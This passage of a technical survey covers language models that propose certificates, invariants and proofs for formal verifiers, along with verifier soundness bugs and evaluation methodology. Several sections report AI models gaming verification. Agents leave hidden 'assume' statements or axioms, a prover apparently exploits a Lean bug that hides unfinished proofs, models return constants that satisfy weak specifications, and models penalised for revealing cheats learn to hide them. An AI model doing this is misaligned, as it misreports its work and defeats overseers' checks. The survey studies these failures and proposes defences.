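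The researchers then wrote reusable instructions for AI agents and tried them in several runs. Two runs with Claude 4.8 left no assumptions, while Codex 5.2 left 46 and Claude 4.6 left 18. For two other versions of the list, Claude 4.6 used no `assume` statements but added eight axioms, which are equally unproved and which a search for `assume` would have missed. Antoneac and colleagues disclosed all of this, but a pipeline that checks only the error count would have accepted all of these proofs.

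### Specifications that allow wrong answers

A complete proof can still establish too little. The method `IndexOf` from the section on annotated programs had three `ensures` lines. The second requires that the key not occur before position `pos`. If that line were removed, the single statement `pos := a.Length` would satisfy the specification without reading any array elements.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, test for this kind of gap. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows several outputs for some input. Dafny can check the evidence for either verdict:

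- To show weakness, DafnyCert supplies another program that verifies against the same specification, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs.
- To show strength, it supplies a small program that calls the method twice on the same input, with a proof that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call only from the method's specification, so the proof covers every program that meets it.

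One benchmark method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification, which the benchmark labelled strong, requires only that the result not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with `result := 0`, and Dafny accepted the replacement. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

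Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. In VeriEquivBench, where a language model wrote the specifications, 252 (70%) of the 359 specifications labelled strong in single-method files were weak. People make this mistake less often. In Dafny-Synthesis, which has human labels, 19 of the 218 methods had a weak specification labelled strong.

A weak specification is sometimes correct, since a task such as "return any shortest route" has several right answers. Even a specification that allows only one behaviour can be wrong, because nobody may have intended that behaviour. The test covers only the specification, so somebody still has to compare it with the program's purpose.

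Verified systems outside benchmarks have had similar gaps. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny that executed each request exactly once, although its specification did not require this. When other researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the system still verified. A later study, *IronSpec*, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

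### Arithmetic that wraps round

The proof for the original running example, where x starts at 3, assumes unbounded integers. An unsigned 32-bit x eventually wraps round and reaches 700. After k passes, x is 3 + 7k modulo 2³², so it equals 700 when 7k ≡ 697 (mod 2³²). Such a k exists because 7 and 2³² have no common factor, so 7 has an inverse modulo 2³².

The same argument works for any target value, so the loop can reach all 2³² values of x. No valid certificate can exclude any of them, yet a verifier that treats x as a mathematical integer accepts the remainder condition. The verifier can reject it by modeling x as a bit-vector, which makes preservation fail at the first wrap, or by adding the obligation that x never exceeds 2³² − 1, which fails because the number of iterations is unbounded.

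CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a gap of this kind in its model of the PowerPC processor. According to Silva and colleagues, the model did not limit the width of a field that holds a constant inside an instruction, although a real instruction has only a fixed number of bits for it.

### Missing obligations and a wrong proof rule

RAINFALL needed extra checks because its language model wrote the obligations and sometimes altered the program. Code written by people can leave out obligations too. Silva and colleagues found that VeriEquivBench's checker for strong specifications omits a comparison when a method both returns and modifies an array. The checker could therefore accept a weak specification as strong, although this did not happen in their tests.

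Discharging a complete list of obligations doesn't prove a certificate valid if the proof rule behind them is wrong. The first section gave the example of B = x³ for a point that moves into an unsafe region with ẋ = 1. If the rule requires only that Ḃ be at most zero where B = 0, even a sound solver accepts this B.

The function B = x describes the same region, x ≤ 0, and fails the same test because Ḃ = 1 at the boundary. The faulty rule therefore gives different verdicts on one region, depending on the formula that describes it. Any of the following changes makes the rule sound for well-behaved dynamics, and each of them rejects x³:

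- Require Ḃ to be strictly negative where B = 0.
- Keep "at most zero", but also require the gradient of B to be nonzero where B = 0.
- Keep "at most zero", but require it at every state.

Cao and colleagues use the first of these in LLM2Cert. They also proved in Lean, for each type of task, that the certificate conditions imply the property. Attempting such a proof would also expose Yarbrough and colleagues' mistake in inferring that a checked box is stable, because the proof cannot be completed without a sublevel set.

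### Conditions relaxed to suit the solver

Some tools, by design, replace the exact conditions with ones their solver can handle. They exclude a ball around the equilibrium, allow a numerical tolerance, or substitute polynomials for functions such as sine.

A substitution of this kind can make a false claim pass. For ẋ = −sin x and V = x², the true derivative is V̇ = −2x sin x. If a tool replaces sin x with x, which is close to it near the origin, V̇ becomes −2x². This is negative everywhere except at the origin, so every trajectory appears to converge there. But x = π is another equilibrium, and at x = 4 the true V̇ is about +6. The substitution is safe only with a bound on its error. Since sin x differs from x by at most |x|³/6, V̇ is at most −2x² + x⁴/3, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 2.4, so trajectories that start in this range do converge to the origin.

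Cao and colleagues measured how many earlier results depend on relaxed conditions. They ran five tools on systems from their benchmark and rechecked every certificate under the exact conditions. One tool found no certificates. The others did as follows:

| Tool | Accepted under its own conditions | Accepted under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 8 | 5 |
| Bound propagation (Vertovec and colleagues) | 4 | 4 |
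| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF | 7 | 3 |
| Different systems solved by at least one tool | 19 | 11 |

The eight certificates that failed the recheck may still be valid. For four of them the solver returned delta-sat, which can also happen when a certificate is valid. The other four, from SynNLF, were rechecked with sum-of-squares conditions, which a valid certificate can fail because a positive polynomial need not be a sum of squares. Only a state that violates an exact obligation would refute a certificate. Some of the eight may also establish a weaker but useful claim, such as convergence to a small ball. The recheck shows that "verified" can mean different things in different papers, so their success rates are hard to compare.

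A cruder relaxation is to count the absence of an answer as a yes, as the invariant generator NumInv does with some timeouts.

### Bugs in neural-network verifiers

A verifier's false claim that a property holds can go unnoticed when other verifiers time out and nobody finds a counterexample. This happened in a 2023 competition for neural-network verifiers. Marabou reported success on every instance of a benchmark of transformer networks, for which no participant had found a counterexample. The result turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

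In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case and offer a remedy, which is to test verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. For each test input, they chose a nearby point and trained the network to misclassify it while classifying other nearby points correctly. In the two networks they examined more closely, these planted counterexamples lay less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, so the usual search methods missed them. The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and any claim to have verified one of these cases is false.

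Two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each made ten false claims in one of their two search modes. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29, while its 2024 version and a fourth tool, PyRAT, made none. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that silently assumed a particular layout for average-pooling layers. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

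All these errors occurred on convolutional networks and transformers, and none on the benchmark's fully connected networks, which are closer to the usual neural certificates. The findings therefore give no direct reason to doubt a particular Lyapunov or barrier function, but they show that widely used verifiers can be unsound for years without anyone noticing.

### Rounding errors

Floating-point numbers have limited precision and range. In the common 64-bit format, the square of 10⁻²⁰⁰ is too small to represent and becomes 0. A program that computes the length of a vector by squaring its entries can therefore return 0 for a nonzero vector. If the program uses this length as a function's Lipschitz constant, it treats the function as if it never changes.

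Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error of this type in an existing certifier, which uses Lipschitz constants to decide whether a small change to an image could alter its classification. They also found two ordinary coding errors, one of which let a network with specially scaled weights pass as robust. The certifier reported that this network was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but they constructed successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

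The certifier's design was also flawed. It used power iteration, which improves a trial vector step by step, to estimate the most that a matrix M can stretch a vector. Any one trial vector gives only a lower bound on this maximum, but a proof needs an upper bound. If the iteration stops early, the estimate is too low and the certificate may be false.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny that uses exact fractions and a sound method for the upper limit, and they gave a machine-checked proof of the code. The proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, and they acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

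### Faults in Lean

A proof assistant's kernel is much smaller than an SMT solver, but it can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and that such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

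The other fault, in how the kernel handled certain data types whose definitions refer to themselves, did affect comparator. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers, that relied on this fault. The developers had a fix one hour after the report, according to their account as quoted by an online commenter, skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The independent checker nanoda did not have this fault, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that Kumar constructed a proof that exploited the kernel fault together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. The developers of nanoda have also fixed that bug.

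More repairs followed. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five soundness bugs, including these two, and two of the five affected users of comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which he found with the company's internal models. According to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people who check only their own code. Because a learned proposer is an untrusted source, these bugs matter for the proofs it produces.

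Faults can also lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in a low-level text function that makes a nonsensical proof appear to have passed. Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. These demonstrations involve contradictions and famous mathematical statements, not invariants, ranking functions, Lyapunov functions or barrier functions.

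### Does training against a verifier find its faults?

People found the Lean faults by deliberately looking for them, often with AI. A proposer can learn to exploit a fault during training without any deliberate search, if doing so happens to earn a reward.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, may be an example. Lean's `apply?` command searches for a useful lemma, and a proof that still contains it is unfinished. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug outside the kernel could hide the usual warning, making an unfinished proof look complete. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three claimed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that were affected. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests, as a plausible guess rather than an experimental finding, that the smaller version of the model learned to exploit the bug and the larger one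 did not, which would help explain why the smaller one did better on some problems.

Tan observed the same tendency with Dafny, even though the verifier worked correctly. The model earned full reward by returning a constant that satisfied a weak specification, or by calling a helper function supplied with the task that already computed the answer.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which models with 4 billion parameters were trained to explain decisions made under formal policies. Deliberately degraded verifiers supplied the reward, while an exact verifier scored every output without influencing that training. With a verifier that was too lenient, the true score ended up lower than that of models trained on the exact verifier in every repetition, and the difference was significant in most. A second lenient verifier, built differently, lowered the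 true score further. But a verifier that is lenient by design gives a model frequent opportunities to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often training finds a very rare fault.

Training probably reinforces exploiting a rare fault more strongly when the problems are harder. On problems that the proposer can solve, valid certificates earn almost all the reward, so training hardly reinforces the exploit. On problems that it cannot solve, or where the claim is false, the fault is the only source of reward. If the proposer made a thousand guesses at each of a thousand such problems, it would trigger a one-in-a-million fault about once.

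Training cannot reinforce an exploit that the proposer never generates. Random guessing would almost never produce the elaborate constructions behind the Lean kernel exploits, but an agent that can read the verifier's source code might find them deliberately, as the discoveries of 2026 suggest. The risk is lower for a system like LLM2Cert, which does not train its model on the verdicts, although it still keeps generating candidates until one passes.

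### How far the defences go

The simplest defence is to keep the statement fixed and let the proposer write only in designated slots. Silva and colleagues regenerate each certificate's template from the original source and reject the certificate if it differs from the template by even one byte outside the slots. LLM2Cert's fixed Lean statements and DafnyPro's check on edits serve the same purpose.

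The contents of the slots need checking too, since an `assume` statement or an axiom can fill a slot as easily as a real proof can. A text search can miss them. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proof that compiled and contained no visible use of `sorry`, the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof, but listing its axioms showed that it depended on `sorry`. Cao and colleagues therefore reject any proof that uses an axiom beyond Lean's standard ones.

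Contradictory assumptions are harder to detect. If no input satisfies a method's precondition, every claim about the method is provable. Silva and colleagues test for this by adding `assert false` at the end of each proof of strength. If Dafny proves that line, the assumptions are contradictory and the certificate is void. The assumptions may still be contradictory if Dafny fails to prove it, because the solver is incomplete.

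Solvers that produce proofs address a different problem, errors in the solver itself. Komendantskaya requires the proof checker to be much simpler than the solver and to come with strong guarantees that its code is correct. The checker should then reject a false "verified" result of the kind SoundnessBench exposes, because the solver could not supply a valid proof for it. But the proof concerns only the query, so checking it cannot reveal a weak specification, a wrong proof rule or the wrong kind of integer. Most neural-network verifiers do not produce proofs.

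Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it relies on software that can have bugs. Lean uses the GMP library for very large numbers. According to *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Some official Lean releases used an older version until August 2026.

A second checker helps, but less than it would if its faults were unrelated to the first checker's. If they were unrelated and each checker passed one bad proof in a million, both would pass only one in a million million. But Lean and a second checker, nanoda, both accepted one of the false proofs that came out of Selsam's reports, because they contained the same mistake, and Kumar's proof exploited a different fault in each. Nanoda did, however, reject or prove immune to the exploits of Selsam's other two faults.

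Developers can also look for faults in the verifier before a model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier before training starts, which means running it on many unusual inputs to see whether it accepts any that it should reject. Like SoundnessBench, fuzzing can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain.

For training, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends that the reward depend on the strictest available check, including the list of axioms. Ma and colleagues go further and let an audit of the submitted program and proof overrule the verifier. They do not audit the model's reasoning, because earlier research found that models penalised for revealing a cheat in their reasoning learn to hide it.

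## Measuring how much a proposer helps

A sound verifier rejects every wrong guess, so even a bad proposer produces no false proofs. A proposer's value depends on how many results it adds to those the verifier finds alone and how much computation it needs, but many published scores measure something else.

### Why "percentage of correct invariants" misleads

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Program Invariants?* (Pei et al., 2023) was the first paper to evaluate language models on this task. Pei and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of Daikon, a tool that runs a program several times and reports conditions that held in every run. They concluded that the models' invariants were about as good as those Daikon finds from five runs.

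*INVBENCH* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), the September 2025 version of the Quokka study, raises two objections to this comparison. First, Daikon does not prove the invariants it reports. Suppose it observes the program that starts at x = 3 and repeatedly adds 7, and no observed run makes more than 50 passes. Daikon may then report x ≤ 353, which is false in longer runs. A model scores a point for giving the same bound, but may score nothing for the correct answer "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7". Second, the comparison can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. If Daikon reports a ≥ 1 for an integer a, the equivalent answer a > 0 counts as wrong.

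A verifier solves both problems, but it also accepts true statements that are too weak to help, such as "x is positive" in the same program. OpenAI's o3 produced verified invariants for 29.2% of the hard programs in the September version, but none of these invariants made verification faster.

Even two invariants that both complete the proof can differ in value. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, give this example:

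```
x = 0; y = 100;
while (y > 0) {
    x = x + 3;
    y = y - 5;
}
assert x > y;
```

UAutomizer, the symbolic verifier that Quokka uses, finds an invariant with 21 cases joined by "or". The equation 5x + 3y = 300 also works. It holds at the start, each pass adds 15 to the left side and subtracts 15 from it, and it implies x ≥ 60 when y ≤ 0. Supplying this equation halves the verification time.

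### Goals, extra goals and total time

Three measures avoid these problems:

- **Goals proved**: the number of programs whose assertion the whole system proves. Trivial truths earn nothing here.
- **Extra goals**: the number of those that the solver does not prove alone within the same time limit.
- **Total time**: the time until the user has an answer, including the time the model takes to write its guess.

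For the third measure, suppose the solver alone needs t₀ seconds. The model takes m seconds, and the two checks of its guess take t₁ and t₂ seconds in parallel. If the user starts the solver and the model together, and the guess leads to a definite answer, the total time is

min(t₀, m + max(t₁, t₂)).

If the guess fails, the total time is t₀. A bad guess therefore costs no waiting time, although it does use extra processors.

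The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Pinto and colleagues tested models on 123 hard tasks, with these averages over three runs:

| Proposer | Correct invariants | Tasks sped up | Time without the model's share | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UAutomizer alone) | – | – | 193 s | 193 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.4% | 37.1% | 155.6 s | 163.4 s |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 43.4% | 18.4% | 162.1 s | 162.9 s |

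GPT-5.2's guesses were correct far more often, but the much smaller model's total time was about the same. The smaller model's successful guesses gave larger speedups on average (16-fold against 11-fold), and it produced them faster. Its total time varied by about 8 seconds between runs, so the half-second difference in the last column is not meaningful.

### Quokka's results

The later version of the study, which introduced the name Quokka, used 866 programs from SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition. Wei and colleagues tested nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the basic setup, each model makes one guess per program, and the baseline is UAutomizer alone.

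GPT-5.2 produced 710 verified invariants. With a limit of 60 seconds, they let Quokka solve 21 programs that UAutomizer did not solve alone. With 500 seconds, the gain was a single program. Wei and colleagues also varied the prompt and the solver:

| Setup | Verified invariants | Extra programs at 60 s | Extra programs at 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 710 | 21 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, two worked examples | 764 | 20 | 2 |
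| GPT-5.2, four worked examples | 756 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, told to reason step by step | 639 | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, with ESBMC as the solver | 455 | 30 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1, with ESBMC as the solver | 399 | 31 | 1 |

Adding two worked examples to the prompt produced 54 more verified invariants but no more solved programs at 60 seconds. With ESBMC in place of UAutomizer, the same model produced far fewer verified invariants but more extra solved programs at 60 seconds. The number of extra goals solved therefore depends on both the proposer and the solver, so these counts can't be compared across papers that use different solvers.

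The gains at 500 seconds are tiny because Wei and colleagues, who wanted to measure speedup, included only programs that UAutomizer can solve within its time budget. Given a long enough limit, UAutomizer solves almost all of them without help. The result shows that GPT-5.2 often saves time, but the experiment did not test whether the model helps with programs that UAutomizer never solves.

Timeouts were a bigger obstacle than false guesses. Wei and colleagues list 546 failures for GPT-5.2. The solver refuted the guess in only 56 of them, and in the rest at least one of the two checks timed out. Wei and colleagues examined 50 timeouts by hand and found five recurring kinds. In one kind, the model merely restated the assertion. For example, one program asserts y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation solved for x, so checking it is about as hard as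 the original task.

UAutomizer also timed out when the guess was c = y. Both variables start at 0 and grow by 1 on each pass through the loop, so Hoare's rule proves the guess in two lines. The program also contains an assertion about a polynomial of degree six, which may have slowed the search. A verifier that only checks the stated obligations would probably have accepted this guess at once.

### Test sets that decide the result in advance

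The September 2025 version had a more negative message. It compared UAutomizer with three existing language-model verifiers (Lemur, Loopy and LaM4Inv) and found that they did not yet offer a significant advantage. Its test set had 226 programs. UAutomizer solved half of them within 30 seconds, and the other 113 took it between 30 and 600 seconds. On this harder half, the tools solved the following numbers:

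| Tool | Within 10 s | Within 100 s | Within 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 0 | 73 | 113 |
| Lemur | 32 | 71 | 73 |
| Loopy | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| LaM4Inv | 0 | 0 | 0 |

UAutomizer's results of 0 and 113 were certain before the comparison began, because the programs were selected by its running time. Lemur's lead at 10 seconds and its deficit at 600 seconds are therefore weak evidence of which tool is better in general. LaM4Inv's zeros are also uninformative, because it needs preprocessing that its developers did not document and so often failed to run properly on new programs.

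The results on the other tools' own test sets are better evidence, since two of those sets were chosen without using UAutomizer. On LaM4Inv's 316 programs, LaM4Inv and UAutomizer each solved 299 within 600 seconds, but UAutomizer solved all of its 299 within the first 10. On Loopy's 469 programs, UAutomizer solved 413 and Loopy 403. The negative conclusion therefore holds for LaM4Inv and Loopy.

Lemur's own harder set has the opposite bias. It contains 47 programs that UAutomizer cannot solve in 600 seconds, so UAutomizer scores zero by design. Lemur solved 19 of them within that limit. To test whether the choice of programs was lucky, Wei and colleagues drew 50 others on which UAutomizer had failed, and Lemur solved 12. The task set of Pinto and colleagues includes 20 programs on which UAutomizer times out, and single guesses from GPT-5.2 solved two or three of these per run. So language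 models can solve problems that a strong symbolic solver cannot, at rates between roughly 13% and 40% in these samples, and a test set without such problems cannot measure this benefit.

Testing only on provable cases also inflates success rates. All 358 programs in the RAINFALL test of Li and colleagues terminate, so a tool that always answered "terminates" would score 100%. Akhond and colleagues sampled their 210 invariant problems from the 429 in a collection of 940 that had a known, verified invariant. GPT-4o's best success rate with worked examples was 76%. If it solved 76% of all 429 and none of the other 511, its rate over the whole collection would be about 35%.

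### Unequal budgets

Quokka can also check eight guesses per program at once. This best-of-8 version solved 41 extra programs at 30 seconds and 3 at 500 seconds, but it runs 16 verifier queries in parallel, two per guess, while the baseline runs one.

Sixteen queries of 30 seconds each use up to 480 seconds of solver time, so the comparison at nearly equal solver time is with UAutomizer working alone for 500 seconds. Best-of-8 solves only three more programs than that even when it also has 500 seconds, so with 30 seconds it can be at most three ahead, and almost all of its advantage disappears. Someone with 16 idle processors who wants a quick answer still benefits, but the fair comparison for that user is with 16 different solvers or solver settings running in parallel.

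Any reported rate also has to include the number of samples. In tests by Akhond and colleagues, GPT-4o without instructions or examples solved 19% of the problems with 10 samples, 32% with 30 and 40% with 50.

Generating guesses can take up a large part of a short time limit. In Quokka, Llama-3.1-8B took 0.3 seconds per guess on average, GPT-5.2 took 1.1 seconds, and o3 took 8.1 seconds, more than a quarter of a 30-second limit.

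"Percentage correct" measures both whether a guess is true and whether the solver can confirm it within a time limit. In the September version, the limit was the time that UAutomizer had originally needed for the whole program. The later version allows 1.2 times as long. If UAutomizer needed 5 seconds, a true invariant that takes 7 seconds to check counts as incorrect in both versions.

The effect may be large. If GPT-5.2 had verified invariants for 710 of the 866 programs, at most 156 can lack one. But its list of failures includes 407 cases in which the guess remained unverified, so the two counts must use different criteria. If the difference is a stricter time limit, that limit changed the status of about 250 guesses.

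### Saturated, familiar and outdated comparisons

A benchmark can't rank tools once most of them solve nearly all its problems. All three OpenAI models that Bharti and colleagues tested solved all 133 Code2Inv programs, so the number solved doesn't distinguish o1 from the much smaller o1-mini. Larger test sets often reuse the same material. In Li, Yan and colleagues' main test of LORIS, 313 of the 460 programs had already been used to evaluate both of its competitors.

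Public benchmarks may also be in the models' training data, sometimes with their invariants. Peled and colleagues acknowledge this for the C loops that they translated into circuits, although the change of language makes direct copying harder. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) fine-tuned small models to write Dafny invariants and checked whether the test programs overlapped with the fine-tuning data. By a standard similarity measure, no test program shared more than 12% of its five-token sequences with any program in that data. The check did not cover the much larger data used in the models' original training. They argue that memorisation from that data is unlikely, because the models solved fewer than 10% of the test programs before fine-tuning. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a model may have memorised an answer and still fail to give it in the required form.

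*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) offers a stronger test. It compares a model's results on programming problems that appeared over a long period before and after its training cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests memorisation, but the later problems might also be harder. Running a symbolic solver on both groups can help check this. If the solver does equally well on both but the model does worse on the later problems, difficulty is a less likely explanation.

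Another simple check is to change a constant so that the old answer becomes wrong. If the running example starts at 5 instead of 3, the invariant must use remainder 5, and a model that still outputs 3 is probably repeating a memorized answer.

The choice of baseline also affects how much a proposer appears to help. Bharti and colleagues compared their reasoning models with Lemur running on GPT-4, so the gain from 107 to 133 programs could come from the new method, the newer models or both. Their only symbolic baseline was ESBMC, which solved 68 programs, and they did not run UAutomizer. Copied figures can also disagree. Bharti and colleagues credit Code2Inv with 92 of the 133 programs, whereas *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gives it 80%, which is about 106. Rerunning the old tool would settle this, but that is not always possible.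 King and Koutavas point out that nobody can now reproduce the early GPT-4 invariant results, because OpenAI withdrew the model from its API in 2026.

Small differences between systems may be due to chance. King and Koutavas used McNemar's test on the programs that exactly one of two systems solved, to test whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. They also corrected for making nine comparisons. One change to the training settings raised the success rate from 48.1% to 50.8% of 472 programs, but this gain of 13 programs was not significant. Because they trained each version once, even a significant result would account only for variation between programs, not between training runs.

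### Freezing the candidates

When a complete system improves, the cause may be better guesses or better checking. These are hard to separate because the verifier's feedback influences the next guess. Cao and colleagues faced this problem with LLM2Cert. Its SMT-only version solved 24 fewer tasks than the full system, but it also proposed different certificates.

The comparison of verifiers described earlier therefore held the full system's 81 successful certificates and all their proof obligations fixed. Because the certificates did not change, the 22 that the SMT solvers failed to verify reflect a limit of those solvers, not worse guesses.

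The frozen set contains only certificates that had already passed the full system, so it leaves out any valid ones that the system failed to prove. A fairer pool would include every candidate from every version. Each verifier would then check the whole pool with a generous time limit. A candidate would count as valid if any sound verifier proves it, invalid if it has a confirmed counterexample, and undecided otherwise. A proposer's score would be the share of its candidates that are valid, and a verifier's score would be the share of valid candidates it accepts.

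Another way to measure the possible gain is to keep the verifier fixed and give it a perfect proposer. Wei and colleagues came close to this in the September version. On 100 synthetic programs, they gave UAutomizer the invariants it had found on an earlier run, which made it 1.86 times as fast on average. A better-written invariant might help more, as the equation 5x + 3y = 300 did, so this speedup is a reference point rather than an upper limit.

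### An evaluation protocol

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems:

1. **Choose the programs before running any tool.** Include some with false assertions. Afterwards, report separate results for programs that the best symbolic solver settles within 30 seconds, within 600 seconds, and not at all.
2. **Test for memorisation.** Include programs written after every model's training cutoff, and altered copies of older programs whose published invariants no longer work.
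3. **Use strong baselines.** Run the best current symbolic solver alone, and also a group of solvers with as many processors as the new system uses. Add a cheap proposer, such as one that lists simple comparisons between variables. Rerun older language-model systems with the same model as the new one.
4. **Fix the budgets.** Set limits of, say, 10, 60 and 600 seconds that include the model's time. Report processor time, the number of guesses and the cost of the model as well.
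5. **Count only settled goals.** Treat every timeout as a failure, but record whether the solver refuted the guess, could not confirm it, or could not prove the assertion from it. Any "proved" verdict on a false assertion is a soundness bug and needs investigation before anyone reports a score.
6. **Report extra goals first.** List the programs that the new system solves and the solver alone does not, and the reverse, at each time limit. Give total time next and the percentage of correct invariants last.
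7. **Freeze all candidates.** Run every verifier on the whole pool, under exact proof conditions. To measure the value of feedback, start from the same failed guesses and compare repairs with an equal number of fresh guesses.
8. **Repeat the experiment.** Make at least five runs, and retrain the model for each if training is part of the method. Use a paired test such as McNemar's for every comparison.
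9. **Publish the evidence.** Release the prompts, exact model versions, raw guesses and solver settings, so that others can recheck the certificates even after the model is no longer available.
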